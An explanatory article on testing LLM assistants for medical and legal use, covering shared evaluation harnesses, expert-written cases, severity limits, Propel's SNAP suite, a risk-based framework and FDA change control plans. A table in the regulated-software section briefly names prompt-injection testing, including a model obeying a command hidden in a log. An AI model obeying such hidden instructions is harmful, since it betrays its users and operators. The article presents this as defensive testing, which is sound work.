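Medical and legal answers depend so heavily on place, date and circumstances that a shared harness may seem the wrong tool for testing them. The argument against using one has four premises:

1. The test cases are generic, so they leave out the rules of a particular hospital or law office.
2. The graders reward answers that resemble a reference answer, whether or not a professional would accept them.
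3. The averages count a dangerous mistake the same as a trivial one.
4. The data are public, so models may have seen the answers in training.

All four are true of many published tests. But the argument groups together the software, the benchmarks supplied with it and the way people use the scores, and a team can change any one of these without changing the others. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, likewise covers the test dataset, the metric and the evaluator separately.

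### Software, content or use

Generic test cases are a flaw in a test suite's content. In *Getting in the Door*, Steenhuis and Westermann (2024) tested whether models could tell which tenants qualified for free legal help in Missouri. They labelled the same 16 scenarios separately under three legal aid programmes' rules and added the relevant programme's rules to each prompt. Two of the programmes should have accepted eight of the tenants each, and the third only two, so no single set of reference answers could be right for all three. Steenhuis and Westermann used their own code, but any harness that accepts private data files could have run the same test.

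Shallow grading is partly due to limits in the harness software. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval* describes a test that asks for the maximum benefit a single person can get from SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. The test passes any answer that includes $292, so "It is no longer $292" would pass too. A model grader with a good rubric could catch this, but Zhao and colleagues found that only 61.4% of harnesses let users set up a model grader, while 89.5% support scoring by fixed rules. A team can choose a harness that supports both, though someone still has to write the rubric.

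The third premise mostly concerns how people use results. In the Missouri test, GPT-4-turbo had the best overall score, an F1 of 0.82, but one of its 20 denials was wrong, and the researchers had designed the prompt mainly to avoid turning away people who qualified. Six lower-scoring models made no wrongful denials and lost points mainly by asking unnecessary questions or accepting too many people. One error is too few to show that GPT-4-turbo was the riskiest choice, but a programme that allowed no wrongful denials would have rejected it.

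The fourth problem is contamination, which occurs when a model learns the answers to published test cases during training. Learning the food-benefit rules themselves is fine, since users want the model to know them. A team can check for contamination by writing new cases of the same kind. Suppose a new model scores 90% on the published cases and 70% on the new ones, while an older model, trained before the cases were public, scores 70% on both. Since the older model does equally well on both sets, they are about equally hard, and the new model has probably seen the published answers.

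The argument therefore supports not relying on a harness's ready-made benchmarks, but it is a poor reason to reject the harness itself. The software does have faults. Users have found scoring errors, and a test can stop working because of a change elsewhere. For example, lm-eval could no longer load a dataset of legal texts from Hugging Face after settings there changed. A team should keep its own copy of every file it needs. It may also have to package the software itself, because only 12 of the 57 harnesses that Zhao and colleagues examined offer a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run.

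### What experts have to supply

| Part of the suite | What the harness can do | What experts have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Load them and send the prompts | Situations from practice, with answers that are right under the local rules |
| Grading | Run the grader and save its verdicts | Rubrics, acceptable alternatives, and graded answers for checking the grader |
| Severity | Report each slice separately | A list of unacceptable failures |
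| Comparison | Store both runs and match the cases | The largest decline they would accept |
| Upkeep | Store versions and dates | The source of each answer and a date for reviewing it |

Experts' time is usually the scarcest resource. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* suggests producing several test cases and reference answers in each review session, so that the work remains useful for years.

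The choice of harness can also save time. Propel chose Promptfoo partly because it can run tests directly from a Google Sheet, which lets experts who aren't programmers write the cases themselves. Reading the results may be harder, because fewer than half of the harnesses in the survey by Zhao and colleagues can produce a dashboard. An engineer may have to turn the log into something a physician or lawyer can read.

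### A procedure with named roles

Suppose a legal aid office has an assistant that tells tenants whether they probably qualify for help. It could build a suite like this:

1. Intake staff collect 150 cases from calls, complaints and past mistakes, and change the details so that nobody can identify the clients.
2. Two experienced intake workers decide the right answer to each case separately, without seeing the assistant's reply.
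3. A supervising lawyer settles their disagreements and records the reasons.
4. The lawyer sets a limit for each kind of mistake according to the harm it could do.
5. An engineer freezes the cases, rubrics, grader and software as version 1, and runs the current assistant to get a baseline.
6. The engineer runs the suite on every change. Someone who didn't build the assistant applies the limits and approves or blocks the release.
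7. The lawyer reviews the cases every three months, and sooner if the rules change.

At five minutes a case, step 2 takes 25 hours of staff time. This is time well spent because reference answers are often wrong. Steenhuis and Westermann examined GPT-4-turbo's nine apparent errors and found that two were mistakes in their own labels. In one case, a landlord had threatened to throw out a tenant with a support animal. The researchers had labelled it a denial, but the model asked which city the tenant lived in. That was a sensible question, because the programme accepts tenants at risk of eviction in Kansas City.

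Some disagreements in step 3 arise because one expert overlooked a rule, and the lawyer only has to correct the label. For others, the lawyer has to add a missing fact or, where the rules allow two readings, accept both answers.

Propel's *Beyond Average* illustrates this last kind of disagreement with five invented food-benefit files, and interprets each one from the viewpoints of a legal aid attorney, an eligibility worker and a programme director. These readers are written personas, so the project can't show how often real professionals disagree. A team could still use the method to look for ambiguous rules before asking its experts to score anything.

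For step 4, the lawyer might set these limits:

| Mistake | Limit |
|---|---|
| Turns away a qualified tenant who has a court date | Any failure blocks the release |
| Turns away another qualified tenant | Any new failure blocks the release until the lawyer has read the reply |
| Accepts a tenant who doesn't qualify | The rate may rise by up to 3 points |
| Asks an unnecessary question | The rate may rise by up to 5 points |

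A tenant who is wrongly accepted may wait on the phone for hours for nothing, while one who is wrongly turned away may never call and could lose their home.

In Promptfoo, one case might look like this:

```
- description: intake-042, version 2
  vars:
    program: Western Missouri
    message: I live in Kansas City. My landlord is threatening
      to throw me out because of my support animal.
  assert:
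    - type: not-icontains
      value: does not qualify
  metadata:
    severity: serious
    rule: housing priorities, November 2026
    review_by: 2027-02-01
```

This check assumes that the assistant must reply with "qualifies", "does not qualify" or a question, as the Missouri tool did. It catches only wrongful denials. A separate grader would have to judge whether any question the assistant asked was useful.

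Like the source fields in the clinical and legal records, the "rule" field lets the team find the cases that a rule change affects. Legal aid offices especially need this, because their priorities can change from week to week as grants start and end. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) applies the same idea on a larger scale. It introduces a benchmark of more than 8,000 questions about UK public health guidance, each linked to the passage it came from.

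### A food-benefits suite on Promptfoo

Propel's project is a documented example of expert-written test cases on an open harness. Its author, Dave Guarino, divided the subject into factual knowledge, awareness of context, practical help and clear communication. One pair of cases describes someone who lost a job two months ago and has $10,000 in the bank. The expected answer is that this person can't get SNAP in Texas, where all applicants face an asset limit, but can in California, where most don't.

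Guarino ran 25 cases on seven models in 2025, and the scores ranged from 48% to 80%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored 80%, but only 2.0 Flash answered the Texas question correctly, a difference that a team comparing only the totals would have missed. When a model failed a multiple-choice question, Guarino often asked for its reasoning or removed the answer options, then used the longer reply to write a new case.

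Propel published the cases and the Promptfoo configuration so outsiders could try them. In *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino's SNAP evals*, Willison (2025) used the series as an introduction to the harness.

The project shows that a subject expert can build specialised tests without writing a new harness. It is weaker evidence that such a suite catches regressions, because Propel describes the 25 cases as illustrative and its write-up compares different models, not successive versions of one product. The write-up also sets no limits by severity. The $292 case needs a review date because the government normally adjusts SNAP benefits every October.

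### A framework for regulated software

The January 2026 paper *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* offers a more complete plan. Its author, Zhiyin Zhou, starts from six kinds of risk and assigns tests to each:

| Risk | Main tests | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Questions with expert answers; checks that the answer matches its sources | Mixing old and current procedures |
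| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests that the assistant should refuse or redirect | Giving clinical opinions when its job is to explain the software |
| Privacy and security | Fictitious personal details planted in the data; hidden instructions in documents | Repeating a planted name |
| Bias | Pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail such as age or ethnicity | Giving large hospitals fuller guidance than small ones |
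| Instability | A frozen regression suite | Weaker refusals after a change of model |
| Deliberate misuse | Attempts to break the rules, with successful attacks saved as new test cases | Obeying a command hidden in a log |

The frozen suite combines important cases from the first four groups with past failures. It runs automatically after a change to the model, provider, prompt templates or search ranking, or after a major update to the documents. Larger changes get more testing, so a new provider might require the full suite and fresh attacks, while a small prompt edit might need only some of the cases.

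Those triggers don't explicitly include a change in the professional standard, such as a new court decision, but the legal aid office's last step covers this.

Zhou has proposed the framework but not shown that it works. Zhou promises a case study of an assistant in a clinical research platform in the abstract, but the paper has only a table of example failures, with no results. Zhou acknowledges that nobody has evaluated the framework across several organisations and that it prescribes no metrics or thresholds. The framework is useful as a checklist, but experts still have to decide how many failures of each kind are too many.

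### Change control plans for medical devices

US medical device rules, which also cover software that counts as a medical device, provide a more formal example of agreeing on tests before an update. A manufacturer normally needs to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can choose to have the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" in advance, and changes that follow the plan don't need a new submission.

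The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that each plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The tests should use acceptance criteria set in advance and data kept separate from training. They should also check features that the manufacturer didn't mean to change.

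The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest one, so that small losses don't add up unnoticed. If an update fails and the problem can't be resolved, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan.

The guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law. But if a manufacturer departs from a plan the FDA has authorised, the agency would generally consider the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", and could have it seized.

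The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. It covers AI-enabled devices on any of the three main routes to market: 510(k) clearance for devices similar to an existing one, De Novo classification for new types of lower-risk device, and premarket approval, mostly for the highest-risk devices. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also sets out when a change still needs a new submission. The rules don't apply to legal assistants or to software for hospital administration. Whether they apply to a health chatbot depends largely on what its maker intends it to do.

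The approach suits planned changes better than unexpected ones from a model provider. The FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a plan to adopt "whatever model our provider recommends next" would probably be too vague. The six examples in the 2024 edition include software for skin lesions and ventilator settings, but no chatbot.

### Private cases and public trust

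The best test cases often come from files that a team can't publish. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), clinicians assessed a model's reviews of real patients, and the researchers analysed performance by case complexity. Such complexity is hard to imitate with invented patients, who tend to have one simple problem. But even a record without a name may identify someone with a rare illness.

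Lawyers also have to consider legal privilege, which lets clients keep confidential communications with their lawyers out of court. A client may lose this privilege if someone shares those communications with outsiders, so a law office should write test cases with invented facts that raise the same legal question as a real file, instead of deleting names from the file.

If the model runs on an outside provider's computers, the provider receives every prompt, even when the test file stays on the team's own computers. The provider of a model grader may also receive the rubric and reference answer. The team should check whether its contracts allow the providers to keep this material or train on it. It also has to protect the run logs, which contain the same information.

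Running an open model locally avoids sending data to a provider. Steenhuis and Westermann included two open Llama models partly for this reason, but the better one scored 0.60, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4-turbo. The gap may be misleading because they had refined the prompt with GPT-4-turbo, and all these models are now old. In any case, test results from an open model are weak evidence about an assistant that uses a commercial one.

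Privacy also makes results harder to check, as with Thomson Reuters's unpublished tests of its legal research tool. A company can reduce outsiders' doubts in several ways:

- Publish the test file's fingerprint before the run. An auditor can later confirm that nobody changed the cases, though this doesn't show that they were good ones.
- Let an independent expert read a random sample of cases under a confidentiality agreement and regrade the stored outputs.
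- Publish the grading instructions, a few invented cases in the same style, and the number of failures at each level of severity.

The FDA divides information in a similar way. Its reviewers receive the full plan, and the agency recommends giving the public a summary, without trade secrets, of the planned changes, test methods and required performance.

If a team uses invented cases for its private test suite and replaces a third of them each year, it can publish the retired ones with their outputs and grades. Outsiders can then check the old grading, while the current cases stay out of training data.
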